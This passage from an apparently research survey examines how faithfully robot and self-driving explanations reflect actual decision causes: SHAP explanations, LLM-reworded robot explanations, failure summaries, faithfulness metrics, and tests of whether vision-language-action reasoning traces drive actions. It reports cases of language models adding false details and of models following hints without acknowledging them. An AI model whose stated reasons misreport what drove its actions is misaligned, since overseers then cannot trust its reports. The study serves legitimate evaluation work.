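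4. It scores how much each fact contributed to the prediction. It keeps the fact with the highest score and any others that score less than 50% below it.
5. Fixed phrases turn the remaining conditions into a sentence.

The score in the fourth step is a SHAP value, which averages how much a fact changes the prediction when added to every possible group of the other facts:

φ(i) = (1/N) · Σ [M(S ∪ {i}) − M(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

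Here N is the number of facts, S is a group that leaves out fact i, M(S) is the model's output when it has only the facts in S, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size. Suppose the car stops if the light is red or the vehicle ahead is stationary, and both are true. The red light scores ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½, because it changes the output only when the other fact is missing. The stationary vehicle also scores ½, so the explanation should include both.

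In a real scene of this kind, the program named only the traffic light, but its counterfactual required both a green light and a free road. A passenger who heard only the first explanation would expect the car to move as soon as the light changed, even with a stationary vehicle in front of it.

The forest used 2,755 labelled frames, a fifth of them for testing, and predicted the right action 75% of the time. This figure may be too high, because the researchers split the frames at random and nearly identical neighbouring frames could have ended up in both training and testing. They also scored how closely the wording matched reference explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the program was relatively certain, one such score ranged from 0.50 for left lane changes to 0.65 for stops. But certainty was a poor guide to quality, because the less certain explanations matched better for moving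 ahead and for left lane changes.

Twenty people with UK driving licences then judged explanations of twelve short clips. On average, 14 of the 20 rated the explanation of a stop as fully correct, but only about 2 did so for a right lane change. For counterfactuals, the averages were 13 for stops and about 7 for moving ahead, which scored lowest of the four actions.

Some errors came from the prediction. In one clip the car changed to the right lane, but the forest predicted that it would go straight on, so the program explained that the car was going straight on because the light was green. In another, the program explained that the car moved left because its next goal was to move right, and its measure of uncertainty for that sentence was zero. The goal was the driver's next recorded action, so the explanation cited something that had not happened yet.

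These sentences describe what the forest used to predict the action. The person driving may have had other reasons.

### Adapting the wording to the person asking

*Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) tested whether people prefer explanations that take account of who is asking. The robot in the study, an assistive robot for a retirement home, keeps a causal log that links each event to the conditions that made the control program produce it. A hand-written dictionary turns the log entries into phrases, which are joined with words such as "because". A small version of the language model Llama then rewrites the result.

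The researchers combined four events, such as the robot offering a resident a menu, with three social roles: family member, resident and technician. For each of the twelve combinations, they generated four wordings by varying the information they gave the language model. Thirty people chose the wording they preferred. The table shows their votes averaged over the twelve combinations.

| Information given to the language model | Share of votes |
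|---|---|
| Causes | 6% |
| Causes and the original question | 6% |
| Causes and the asker's role | 16% |
| Causes, question and role | 72% |

Including the question helped the model use the right pronouns. Without it, the robot once greeted Alberto when his child had asked the question. The listener's role changed the tone, so technicians heard about facial recognition and "autonomous mode". But most participants were technical staff at a university who imagined being in each role, so their votes measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

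The preferred wordings also contained details that were not in the log. All 30 participants chose a version in which the robot told a family member that Alberto had not eaten yet, although the log recorded only that he had not ordered food. When the robot was asked why it was moving around "my father's room", 87% of participants preferred an answer in which it accepted that it was in his room and added that it might remind him of his medication. The log recorded neither the room nor any medication.

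Wordings of the same event could contradict each other. In one version, the robot offered Alberto the menu because he had no therapy session scheduled, and in another, because he had just finished one. The dictionary used a single phrase for both situations, and the language model interpreted it in different ways. The study describes its method as preserving factual accuracy. That may be true of the log, but the method does not check the final wording.

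The robot also has to identify the asker's role, which it did correctly for 76 of 90 questions written by participants. A mistake could result in the wrong tone, or in telling a visitor mistaken for family about a resident's health. The study recommends that robots not mention sensitive information aloud to residents, and suggests electronic badges to confirm who is asking. In a shared room, it may be better to show a truthful answer on a private screen than to say it aloud.

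### Summarising a failure in layers

A robot that has failed at a long task has far more data than a language model can usefully read. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) reduces this data to three layers. The lowest layer contains a scene graph for each moment and labels for sounds, such as something dropping. The middle layer keeps only the moments when the graph changes, a sound starts or ends, or the robot completes a subgoal. The top layer describes the scene at the end of each subgoal.

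The language model GPT-4 first reads the top layer and judges whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If one failed, the program retrieves the earlier key moments and prompts GPT-4 to explain the failure. If all succeeded but the task still failed, it prompts GPT-4 to identify what was wrong with the plan. In one example, the robot could not put a pot on the stove at 00:44. The middle layer showed that it had dropped the pot eight seconds earlier, so the explanation could give the drop as the cause as well as report that the pot was missing.

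The researchers tested the system on 100 simulated failures and 30 on a real robot arm that a person controlled remotely. An execution failure is a mistake in carrying out an action, and a planning failure is a mistake in the plan. The table shows the percentage of explanations that human evaluators judged correct and informative.

| Version | Simulated execution failures | Simulated planning failures | Real execution failures | Real planning failures |
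|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Top layer only | 76.7 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 71.4 |
| No separate stages of questions | 46.5 | 61.4 | 43.8 | 71.4 |
| Language model writes the summary | 55.8 | 57.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 |
| No sound | Not tested | Not tested | 50.0 | 78.6 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to choosing content. When a language model summarised the raw observations itself, it often left out the cause. One explanation mentioned that the robot had failed to pick up an egg, but not that the fridge was closed. Rules for selecting key moments worked better, probably because they did not require the model to predict what would matter.

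In simulation, the system received the true objects and their states, which helps to explain the higher scores there. The real tests also included few cases. Still, the explanations helped a planner correct 79.1% of the simulated execution failures, compared with 41.9% without them.

RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), also selects key events for a language model to narrate. Its developers used REFLECT as a baseline but left out its audio input because their robot had no microphone. Given how much sound helped with real execution failures, the omission may have put REFLECT at a disadvantage.

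### One explainer for each part of the robot

The methods so far use one process for every question, but a fault in navigation and an odd recommendation may need different kinds of explanation. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, gave each module of a household robot its own explainer:

- For task planning, a language model reads the instruction, the plan and any errors.
- For navigation, a language model reads filtered logs.
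- For asking people for help, a causal model finds a change that would have led to success.
- For speech, a template reports when a message took too long.
- For recommending pizzas, a method called LIME finds the ingredient that most influenced the choice.

A selector decides which explainer answers. If a skill failed or the plan was invalid, it chooses the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

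The researchers recreated 20 situations on a real robot, such as an obstacle in its way or a person refusing to help. Combining each situation with three versions of the task and three of the question gave 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the answers.

| Method | Gave the root cause | Included false information | Gave the cause with nothing false | Average time |
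|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

The merged version usually found the cause but added problems that didn't exist. When the robot could not navigate because it was plugged into its charger, HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged explanation added, incorrectly, that the plan had been wrong because it skipped the kitchen. A user who believed this might rewrite a correct plan.

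HEXAR selected the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. The exception was a question about why the robot had not gone to the living room. The plan had left out that step, but the selector chose the navigation explainer, which found nothing to report.

These results come from one robot, and three of the researchers judged the answers, though without knowing which method had produced each one. The set-up also made selection fairly easy, since most situations had a single fault and the failed skill was often recorded. The self-driving car that stopped near cyclists would be a harder test. The car had recorded no planner failure, and a question about the stop could easily go to the planner's explainer, even though the right answer was in the emergency braking procedure.

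### Templates and language models compared

A template can only insert the facts it receives, so it would never have invented a medication reminder. It can still state a wrong cause, as the commentary program did, and its text may be hard to use. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, using a simulated rescue game where one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. They approximated each agent's behaviour with a decision tree, then used either a template or a language model to put the path through the tree into words.

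In a study with 29 participants, people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 18 times as high with the language model's text as with the template's, and 4 times as high as with no explanation. These figures suggest that people predicted less accurately with the template than with no explanation, although the researchers did not report testing this directly. The template only put the tree's conditions into text, so a better-written template might do well. The language model's explanations helped people predict about as well as a human expert's, but people preferred the expert's.

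Accuracy also depended on what information the language model received. Some situations fitted two strategies, exploring first or clearing rubble first. When the agent was exploring in these situations, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of cases if it had the path through the tree. It never did so when it had only examples of past behaviour, because it assumed the agent's goal was to clear the rubble.

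Participants had to mark false statements, but their marks were not significantly related to where these errors were. In interviews, some preferred explanations they knew did not fit the agent's strategy.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) compared language models with a method that calculates causes from a robot's behaviour tree. HEXAR's explainer for asking people for help builds on this method. The language models often gave reasons that were not causes, sometimes didn't follow the required format, and took far longer. This is evidence against using them to find causes, but they may still be good at wording causes found by another method.

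For an urgent warning, a template seems the better choice because its few words are predictable and take no time to generate. A language model is more useful for follow-up questions, provided it receives only the selected causes and a program checks its answer. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, whose language model produced the 941-word text mentioned earlier, recommend inspecting sample explanations and adjusting the prompts before use. Inspecting samples would catch an unreadable answer but would probably miss a false detail in a fluent one.

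### The cyclist in three versions

The passenger needs one sentence, ideally before the car slows: "The car is braking because a cyclist is approaching the crossing ahead." If she asks why it is braking so early, the answer is "The road is wet, so the car needs more room to stop."

The developer needs the values that triggered the braking and the results of changing them:

"The system predicted a conflict with cyclist-1 because the car would reach the crossing point in 2.3 s and the cyclist in 3.0 s, and the 0.7 s gap was below the 1.0 s limit. The car needed 30 m to stop on the wet road and had 28 m left. Without the cyclist, it would not have braked. On a dry road, it would have braked at 18 m. Removing the van would have changed nothing in this model, but the model does not cover delays in detection."

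The investigator needs the same facts in order, with the gaps marked:

"The car was travelling at 12 m/s on a road it had recorded as wet. It began to brake 28 m from the point where its path crossed the cyclist's. She was 15 m from that point and riding at 5 m/s. The planner predicted a conflict and calculated that the car needed 30 m to stop. In the causal model, removing the cyclist prevents the braking, and a dry road delays it. Under the planner's rule, the car should have begun braking at 30 m. It may have braked late because of the interval between the planner's checks, or because the parked van hid the cyclist. Knowing when the car first detected her would help to decide between these explanations."

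### A rule for shorter versions

Every shorter version can leave facts out or use more general terms, but the full record must support each statement it makes. The passenger's first sentence meets this requirement because the record shows the cyclist approaching, and the car would not have braked without her. Leaving out the wet road does not change either fact.

"The car braked in time to avoid hitting a cyclist" is misleading, even though it sounds like a simpler version of the same event. At constant speed, the two would have narrowly missed each other. The car also braked too late to stop before the crossing point. At the braking rate the planner assumes, the car's front would reach that point after about 3.3 seconds, when the cyclist's front wheel would be only 1.7 m past it. A bicycle is about that long, so braking this late could have brought them closer together. A language model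 could easily add the claim about a collision because people expect it in a story about a car braking for a cyclist.

A true sentence can also mislead. "The car braked because the road was wet" names a real cause of the braking at 28 m, but a passenger would probably conclude that the car would not have braked on a dry road, when it would have braked 10 m later. "The car braked early because the road was wet" avoids this problem because it attributes only the timing to the wet road. The rule should therefore cover what a listener is likely to infer as well as what the words state.

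A program could apply much of the rule by splitting each message into claims. It would look up "a cyclist was approaching" in the scene graph and "the car braked because of her" in the causal test results. It could then remove any claim without a match or send it to a person to check. What readers are likely to infer from a message is harder to check automatically, so developers would have to test common wordings on people.

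Even perfect agreement between the versions does not make them faithful, because all three would repeat any error in the causal tests.

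## How to test whether an explanation gives the robot's actual reasons

A passenger hears that the car braked because a cyclist was approaching the crossing. That sentence can go wrong in four places.

| Where the error lies | What might have happened | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The scene graph misreports the scene | The "cyclist" was a plastic bag | Compare the graph with the sensor data |
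| The causal model misreports the planner | The planner was braking for a red light and never checked for conflicts | Rerun the planner itself on a changed scene |
| The wording misreports the causes | A language model added that the car had avoided a collision | Compare each claim with the test results |
| The policy never used the graph | A separate detector saw the cyclist, but the planner did not | Change the graph alone and see whether the action changes |

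A mistaken label in the scene graph doesn't make an explanation unfaithful if the planner acted on that label.

Errors can also hide one another. The test-track car's emergency braking made up for its planner's failure to detect cyclists, so only a test of the planner could have shown that the explanation was false.

### Why human approval is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's reasoning. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Reference answers written by people don't help either, because they describe what the model should have considered, and wrong decisions need explaining too.

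Measuring whether an explanation helps people do their job can also mislead, because an explanation can help without giving the actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would learn to accept the answers with highlighted content words, and their results would improve, although those words played no part in the program's decision. Similarly, a car's display could help a safety driver by naming a random road user when the planner was certain and a random tree when it was not.

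### Explanations written by onlookers

Much of the research on driving explanations has nevertheless relied on human judgement, starting with the training data. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a set of 6,984 dashcam videos with more than 77 hours of human driving. Online workers who knew American road rules watched the videos, imagined they were driving instructors, and typed what the driver was doing and why, for about 26,000 actions in total.

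The explanations are therefore an observer's guesses about decisions made by a human driver, not a self-driving car. Kim and colleagues themselves called them rationalisations and noted that nobody could collect a vehicle controller's real reasons.

Researchers trained one network to drive and a second to write explanations. To bring the explanations closer to the driving network's actual reasons, they made the second network attend to the same parts of the image as the first. In one version the second network used exactly the driving network's attention, in another it was trained to match that attention loosely, and in a third it could attend to any part of the image. Human judges rated 62.4%, 66.0% and 64.0% of the explanations as correct, respectively. They therefore rated explanations tied to the driving network's attention about the same as those that ignored it, and with 250 clips the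 small differences could easily be chance.

BDD-X is still a benchmark for driving explanations, according to *X-Blocks* (2026). In some newer work, a large model writes the explanations, which raises another problem. An annotator that is told the car braked can pick out something in the scene to justify it. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) describes a way to measure this, in which the same model explains the same 100 scenes twice, with and without the recorded future path, and nothing else changes.

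*CausalDriveBench* (2026) labels each visible object in its scene graphs as active, dormant or a distractor. Researchers could use these labels to choose what to change in an experiment, with active objects as suspected causes and distractors as controls. The labels alone don't show what a particular car responded to, because they describe what matters in the scene.

### Rerunning the decision

The first step is to replay the logged decision without changing anything. If the car doesn't brake again, either the log is missing something the decision depended on or the software uses random numbers. If it does brake, the log is probably complete enough to experiment with, but the replay hasn't identified a cause. Repeating the unchanged replay shows how often the decision varies on its own. In later tests, a change has to alter the decision more often than that to count as evidence of a cause.

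The next step is to remove the cited cause and rerun the software, which is easy when the planner takes a list of objects as input. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) does this in a driving simulator, deleting one object at a time and measuring how the driving changes. The researchers use these changes to judge the planner's attention weights, numbers that people often read as a measure of what mattered.

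A policy that takes camera images is harder to test, because someone has to repaint the scene. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe a careful procedure:

1. Find the object that the model's own text cites, and check that it is a single thing that can be removed.
2. Mark its outline in every frame and every camera that shows it, and correct the outlines by hand.
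3. Fill the area with plausible background, and remove the object's shadow, reflections and glare as well.
4. Discard the scene if any trace remains, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.
5. Rerun the model with the same settings and random seed.

Five people rated three editing programs on how realistic and complete the removal was. The highest-rated program averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. The researchers attribute its higher score to how it handled shadows and glare.

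A common test of explanations for image classifiers replaces the pixels an explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The choice of replacement matters because a network may react to an unnatural image rather than to the missing object. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking changed depending on whether the pixels were replaced with, for example, noise, a single colour or a local average. None of the standard replacements both removed the information and kept the image natural.

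Removing an uncited object in the same way provides a control. If the car stops braking whichever object is removed, the editing itself may be the cause. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, applied such controls to five small vision-language models they had trained to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. They took video from just before accidents and masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a patch of background. One model changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was masked, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was masked, and 45.8% when background was masked. For every model and training method, masking the cause changed decisions at most 5 percentage points more often than masking an irrelevant object. People who did the same task changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked.

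Without the controls, 45.7% would have looked like good evidence that the model responded to the hazard. The experiment doesn't show whether the masks confused the models or their decisions were unstable. Replaying the unaltered videos would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Adding a cause and planting a reason

Removing one object at a time misses causes that have a backup. If a cyclist and a red light are each enough to make the car brake, it still brakes when either one is removed. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting from an empty scene and adding one object at a time. The car would then brake for the cyclist alone and for the light alone, so the test finds both causes.

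Adding objects to an empty scene has the opposite weakness, because it shows what would be enough to cause a decision rather than what did cause it. The planner that checks the light first would also brake for a cyclist at an otherwise empty crossing, so the test would count her as a cause even though she played no part in the original decision. The test also misses causes that work only in combination. Adding just a wet road or just a parked van doesn't make the car brake, even if the van delayed the original braking by hiding the cyclist.

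Changing groups of facts covers more of these cases. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) searches failed simulation runs for the smallest set of elements whose change alters the outcome. Altered runs built from these sets stayed closer to the original run than those from two other methods in almost every setting. Small changes help because they leave fewer other differences that could explain the result.

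*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists for a model whose true reasoning is unknown, so researchers sometimes build a system whose reasons they know. Omeiza and Kunze list one such method, data staining. Researchers plant a cue in the training data so that the model learns to rely on it, then check whether the explanation names the cue.

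To test an explanation program for a car, a developer could write a planner that brakes only for red lights and run the program on scenes that also contain cyclists. If the program attributes the braking to the cyclists, it is describing what a sensible driver would do rather than the planner's actual reasons. If it correctly identifies the lights, that is some evidence that it works, but it might still fail on a large learned policy whose reasons are more complicated.

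### A worked count

In a hypothetical test, a developer collects 100 scenes in which the car braked and the explanation cited a cyclist. When she removes the cyclist and reruns the car's software, the car no longer brakes in 62 of them. When she instead removes an unrelated object of similar size, the car no longer brakes in 5.

The difference is 57 percentage points. If the scenes are a random sample, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the difference isn't due to chance. It isn't due to the editing either, provided both removals disturb the image to a similar degree. The braking therefore often depends on the cyclist in scenes like these.

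The result doesn't mean that 57 of the explanations are true and 43 are false. In the 38 scenes where the car still braked, the explanation may have been wrong, but a red light may also have made the car brake, or the editing may have left the cyclist's shadow. Removing suspected causes in pairs would help distinguish these possibilities. An investigator also can't apply the 57 points to a single crash. She has to repeat both removals several times in that scene and see whether only the cyclist's removal stops the braking.

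Replacing the cyclist with a litter bin of the same size would show whether the car was responding to a cyclist or to any solid object.

Rerunning all the software doesn't show which part responded. The test-track car would have done very well by this measure because of its emergency procedure, so the developer would also have to rerun the planner separately.

The sample is also limited to scenes where the explanation cited a cyclist. A program that cited a cyclist whenever one was in view could score the same 57 points without any access to the planner. To rule this out, the developer also needs scenes in which a cyclist is visible but the explanation cites something else. If the explanations are accurate, removing the cyclist from those scenes should seldom prevent the braking.

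### Policies that rely on the wrong cue

A learned policy may act for a reason that no onlooker would think of. In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce what a human expert did in recorded situations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road it drives badly, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. An identical network trained on images without the dashboard learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

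Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right reason. For a self-driving car, a common cue is its own past motion. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and others for policies that drove in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's recent positions.

| Policy | Prediction error on recorded driving | Interventions needed | Collisions |
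|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. Both counts varied widely, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the inputs in several standard control tasks and games. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes confused policies as accurate on recorded data but poor once their own actions determine their next inputs.

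Researchers have proposed many remedies. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act under every possible choice of which inputs count as causes (2ⁿ choices for n inputs), then use a limited number of trials or questions to an expert to identify the best choice. Other developers randomly hide the car's past motion during training, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals specifically with policies that repeat their previous action.

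The problem remains open. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes end-to-end driving models as using biases in their data as shortcuts, and proposes another training method to prevent it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this kind of failure as a persistent risk of imitation learning. Its examples include policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robot arms that respond to the camera's viewpoint instead of their instructions. So far each case has needed its own fix or the burdensome remedy of consulting an expert during operation, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

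Causal confusion makes false explanations especially convincing. For the network that brakes in response to the dashboard light, "it braked because of the pedestrian" would fit nearly every recording, and an explanation program trained on what onlookers write would never mention the light. Removing the pedestrian from the image exposes the error, because the network keeps braking as long as the light stays on.

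The same effect can make a true explanation look false. Suppose that a cyclist first made the car brake. If a tester removes the cyclist from the images but keeps the recorded speed, which shows the car already slowing, a policy that copies its own past may keep slowing. Manalu and colleagues keep the recorded motion in their tests so that only the image changes. That is good practice, but the replay should then start before the car first reacts. Running the changed scene in a simulator, where the car's new actions determine its later speed, would be better still.

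### Simplified stand-in models

When a policy is too complex to read, researchers often explain a simpler model that imitates it. LIME, which the household robot HEXAR used to explain its pizza recommendations, works this way. It makes many altered versions of one input and records what the original model does with each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to versions that resemble the original input, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

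A weighted sum can't represent every kind of decision. Suppose a planner brakes if there is a cyclist, a red light or both. If all four combinations count equally, the closest weighted sum is

braking = 0.25 + 0.5 × cyclist + 0.5 × red light

where each cause is 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a cyclist alone it gives 0.75, although the planner always brakes for her, and for an empty crossing it gives 0.25, although the planner never brakes there. A planner that brakes only if both are present gets a different constant, −0.25, but exactly the same two weights. The weights therefore can't tell a passenger whether either cause was enough or both were necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to an assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which they don't endorse.

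The usual check on a stand-in is fidelity, the share of cases in which it makes the same decision as the original. High fidelity is necessary but not sufficient, because two systems can make the same decision in every scene for different reasons, as in the example of the planner that checks the light first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another check, which is whether the weights add up to the change in the model's output. Methods designed to have that property pass automatically, so passing is no evidence that the individual weights are right.

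Stand-ins are still useful for suggesting which causes to test on the original policy.

### Checking the measures themselves

Researchers often reduce faithfulness to a single score so that they can compare many explanations automatically. Two common scores are comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when someone removes the cited facts, and sufficiency, which measures how well its confidence holds up when only those facts remain. When the planner that brakes for either a cyclist or a red light encounters both, the explanation "because of the cyclist" gets the top score for sufficiency, since the planner still brakes when only the cyclist remains, but zero for comprehensiveness, since removing the cyclist changes nothing.

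In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two scores, and a third based on small changes to the input, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They regard faithfulness as a shared but incomplete requirement. Whoever tests it must still choose which comparisons to make, what result counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results, and justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. For example, a passenger who wants to predict the car's next stop may care more about sufficiency, while an investigator who asks what would have prevented a crash needs comprehensiveness.

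Some tests can give high scores to bad explanations. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing tests based on altering images often do not reliably distinguish valid explanations from random ones. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong explanation method that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

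Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven measures of how faithful a language model's explanations are, using cases where the reasons for its answers were known. They changed a model so that one version treated Berlin as the capital of France and another treated London as the capital. Both versions answered "no" when asked whether Paris was the capital, but an explanation that cited Berlin was faithful only to the first version, and one that cited London only to the second. A good measure should score the matching explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

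No measure beat guessing on every task and model. One measure, which replaces a model's written reasoning with dots, picked the right explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for another on the same task. Some failures may not reflect flaws in the measures, because attempts to change the models' beliefs did not always succeed. Measures that gave only a yes-or-no result did worst, probably because they often gave both explanations the same result, which counted as a failure.

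The result of a faithfulness test can depend as much on the program that scores the responses as on the experiment. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 cases in which a language model had changed its answer to follow a misleading hint, and used three automatic classifiers to check whether the model's text acknowledged the hint. The classifiers gave faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One model ranked first out of twelve under one classifier and seventh under another. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that one of the measures it proposed ran opposite to an outside criterion.

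Most of this evidence comes from text and photographs, and robot explanations are easier to test in some ways. A tester can tell more easily whether a car braked than whether a paragraph acknowledged a hint, and a simulator can remove a cyclist without leaving a hole in the image. Developers should still test any score on a planner whose reasons are known before relying on it, and report the raw counts from the removals and controls with the score.

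### Interpretable designs and later explanations

The need for all this testing is a reason to prefer a robot whose decisions people can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Rudin's argument that models designed to be interpretable should give more faithful explanations than methods applied afterwards to a model nobody can read. The tree-like planner that brakes because a listed condition is true can be explained without a substitute model. Omeiza and colleagues add that plain-language explanations are easier to obtain from interpretable models, although they don't expect untrained people to read the models themselves.

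Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Attention maps were considered inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on them. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier driving system in which filtering out the regions that had no effect on the controls removed about 60% of the map's strongly highlighted area.

The main objection to interpretable designs is that they may drive worse. Kim and colleagues tested this by forcing their driving network to concentrate its attention on fewer regions, which made its maps easier to read. The average error in predicted acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.33 at the mildest setting, to 2.68 at the next, and to 5.02 at the strongest. These are errors in imitating human drivers on recorded video, though, and the GTA V results show that such errors can be a poor predictor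 of how well a network drives. In the simulated kitchen described earlier, the robot arm that acted only through a pruned scene graph did slightly better than the one that used camera images, so interpretable designs don't always perform worse.

A safer system is preferable to a more readable one, but a policy that relies on a shortcut can look safe until the shortcut fails. When two designs perform about equally, the readable one seems clearly better, partly because it is easier to test. For example, a developer can delete a cyclist from a planner's list of objects thousands of times without editing any images.

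That advantage applies only to the readable steps. If a neural network produces the list, someone still has to alter the camera images to find out why it recorded a plastic bag as a cyclist.

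## Whether the written reasoning of vision-language-action models drives their actions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model driving a car may write a reasoning trace such as "Slow down because a cyclist is approaching the crossing" before it brakes. The trace may not have caused the braking, because the part of the model that chooses the path usually has access to the camera images too and could produce the same braking without using the trace. If the braking does depend on the trace, changing it to "Keep your speed because the crossing is clear" should change what the car does.

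### How the text can reach the action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. A driving VLA uses its input x (images, recent motion and instructions) to write a text c and then produce a path a. Manalu and colleagues write the last step as p(a | c, x), the probability of a path given both the text and the input.

The four models they tested connect text and action in three ways.

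| Model | What it writes | What produces the path |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Several steps of reasoning | The same language model, which continues after the text with action tokens that stand for movements |
| ORION | Answers to a series of questions about the scene | A separate planner, which reads a numerical code from the language model but not the text |
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 | One sentence that gives a decision and its cause | A separate action generator, which reads the language model's internal state |

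NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the third design. The action generator starts with random values for acceleration and steering and refines them step by step into a path covering about six seconds. At each step, it uses the numbers that the language model stored while processing the images, the car's motion and the written reasoning. The images can therefore affect the path directly as well as through the reasoning.

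### Editing the text

To find out whether the path depends on the text, Manalu and colleagues gave each model an edited version of its own reasoning and had it produce a new path from the same images. They tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM, and AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models on 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They made five kinds of edit:

- delete the text
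- replace it with filler (dots and line breaks) of the same length
- swap in a decision from another scene
- have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"
- negate the decision using a fixed template

Any change of wording might disturb a model slightly. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

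effect of an edit = distance between edited and original paths − distance between paraphrased and original paths

For comparison, they measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average effect of each edit as a percentage of that distance. A negative value means the paraphrase moved the path more than the edit did.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate |
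|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more when their text was removed than when its meaning was changed. This may be partly because the last three edits changed only some of the text, namely AutoVLA's rationale for its action and the justification that follows a recommended action in ORION. The rest of the text may still have indicated the original decision. In the Alpamayo models, these edits covered the whole sentence.

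Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning and barely to deletion, so the content of its text affects its path. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the rewritten decisions. The researchers treat the two models as differing only in their final training, but NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a product page, lists a different underlying language model for each, so the extra training may not be the only reason for the difference.

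The largest effect of a change in meaning was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and the researchers conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. But that comparison is very demanding, because blanking the cameras moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by more than 9 m on average. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move it by perhaps a metre or two, even if the model follows the new text perfectly. The rewritten decisions moved the endpoint by 2.1 m more than the paraphrases did, which is over half the width of a typical lane.

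The distances also don't show which way the path moved. If the text is edited to "nudge right" and the path shifts left, the shift still counts as an effect of the text. A more informative test would compare the path after each edit with the paths the model produces when it writes the same decision itself.

### Removing the object that the text cites

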